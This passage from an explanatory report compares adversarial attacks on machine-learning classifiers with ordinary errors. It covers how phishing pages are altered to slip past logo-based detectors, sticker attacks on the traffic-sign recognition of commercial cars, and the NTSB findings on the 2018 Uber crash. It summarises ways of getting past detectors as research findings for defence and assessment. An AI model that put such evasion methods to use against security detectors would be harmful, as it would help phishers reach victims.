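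When Ji and colleagues altered logos, both visible changes and optimised perturbations badly weakened the detectors that rely on logos. A phisher with enough skill could therefore probably succeed with perturbations. But if changing a logo's colour also works, phishers have little reason to learn how to compute them.

### The cost of an attack

A phishing page has to fool its victims as well as the detector. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people. Half judged a mixture of genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. For the other half, the phishing pages had all got past a detector, either one the researchers had built or the security company's.

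The researchers made their own pages by adding small images, typing errors, a visible password or a new background. Typing errors made people more suspicious, but pages with the other three changes fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did. The pages that real phishers made were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. The participants all knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than normal visitors.

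Crude tactics may therefore lose a phisher some victims. A perturbation attack that left the page looking normal would avoid this loss, which is a reason to expect phishers to use such attacks if detectors become harder to fool with simpler methods.

An attacker seldom has only the detector to get past. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, including the repeated queries an attacker might use to probe a network. The system uses deep learning mainly in its last layers, which few events reach. It also takes some time to act, so a spammer can't easily tell which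 change affected the result.

Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave any cost in money.

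### Tests on commercial cars

Many new cars use a camera to read traffic signs and show the driver a stop sign or the current speed limit. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could stop commercially available cars with this feature from recognising signs.

The researchers tested four of these five car models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not reveal which one they left out. The attacks used printed stickers on the signs. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two publicly available networks and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

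The researchers used three attack methods with two networks to make six kinds of sticker for each sign. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one did both), which made 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

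| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Car remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the same attacks to other networks. Their results predicted poorly which attacks would work on the cars. One method had transferred 89.8% of the time, and its inventors had also reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this test. Another had transferred only 18.9% of the time, but one of its stickers fooled the second car in every run.

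Three runs are too few to rule out any particular attack, because one that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But 28 combinations with no successes are good evidence that most of these attacks rarely work on these cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once.

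If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, it hides a real sign throughout with probability $p^n$ and creates a false one at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for the test set attack. With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the attacker hides a real sign only 35% of the time but creates a false one almost every time. Successive camera frames are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account for attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90%, some of the rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

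Memory can't explain the whole result, however. Every attack failed on the first car, which had no such memory, and the only car the stickers fooled did have one. The cars' networks may differ too much from the two public ones for most of these attacks to transfer.

The experiment also tested only the harder task of hiding a sign, so the low success rate doesn't apply to attacks that create false signs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. All the tested cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run, but 15 runs in good light aren't enough to show how often they make intrinsic errors in ordinary traffic.

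### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tried to deceive the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash with access to the car's recorded data.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the system labelled the woman as the car approached.

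| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | None, partly in the car's path |

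The labels in the table came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and not from the car's cameras, so these were not strictly errors in image classification. The crash still resembles an intrinsic error because a system misclassified an ordinary scene that nobody had altered.

The wrong labels were dangerous mainly because of how the rest of the software used them. The system detected the woman repeatedly as she crossed the road, but each time her label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown which way she was moving. It treated an object labelled "other" as standing still, and assumed that one labelled as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

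By a rough calculation, the car was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected her, travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking while it was still about 2.1 seconds away from her. The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

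Even then the car did not brake hard, and it hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so the software held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the driver to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would only sound a warning and slow the car gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it was designed to be during Uber's tests.

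The last safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely used its video recordings to check whether the remaining operator was paying attention. The NTSB concluded that the company's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash.

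A steady, correct label would probably have helped, because the system could then have used the woman's speed and direction. But Uber could also have prevented the crash, or made it less severe, without improving the classifier. After the crash, it changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber gave the NTSB its own estimate that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

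The crash fits Gilmer and colleagues' point about stop signs. Classifiers will make mistakes on the road with or without attackers, so a car that depends on a correct label every time is unsafe.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

In the Uber case, a misclassification without any attacker contributed to a death, while Apruzzese and colleagues found no reported incident that came from an adversarial example. But the two kinds of failure have very different chances of appearing in public records, so we can't conclude from this that intrinsic errors do more harm than perturbation attacks.

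A successful attack may go unnoticed, especially if the image looks normal, and many organisations would not know what to look for. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 5 of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. By contrast, police and sometimes federal investigators look into a death on a public road, and they can demand the data. Less serious failures may never become public. The phishing detector's 9,000 uncertain pages became known only because the company agreed to share its data. Even self-driving car companies' safety reports to the US government were still voluntary when the NTSB finished its investigation, and it recommended making them compulsory.

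A count of cases is also misleading without the number of inputs it came from. Suppose a system handles 10 million ordinary images and 1,000 attacked ones in a year. It misclassifies 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary images and half of the attacked ones, for a total of 1,000 intrinsic errors and 500 successful attacks. An attacked image is 5,000 times as likely to cause an error as an ordinary one, yet intrinsic errors are twice as common as successful attacks. If the operator notices every intrinsic error but only a tenth of the successful attacks, its records will contain 20 times as many intrinsic errors as attacks.

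Large collections have the same problem. Ji and colleagues started from 15.7 million web addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported as phishing. Their program could open only 6.1 million of them, and the list did not include pages that nobody had reported. They then kept at most 1,000 pages from each group of similar ones so that a few very common designs would not dominate the results. This makes the test of the detectors fairer, but the share of pages that use a tactic in the final collection no longer estimates how often phishers use it.
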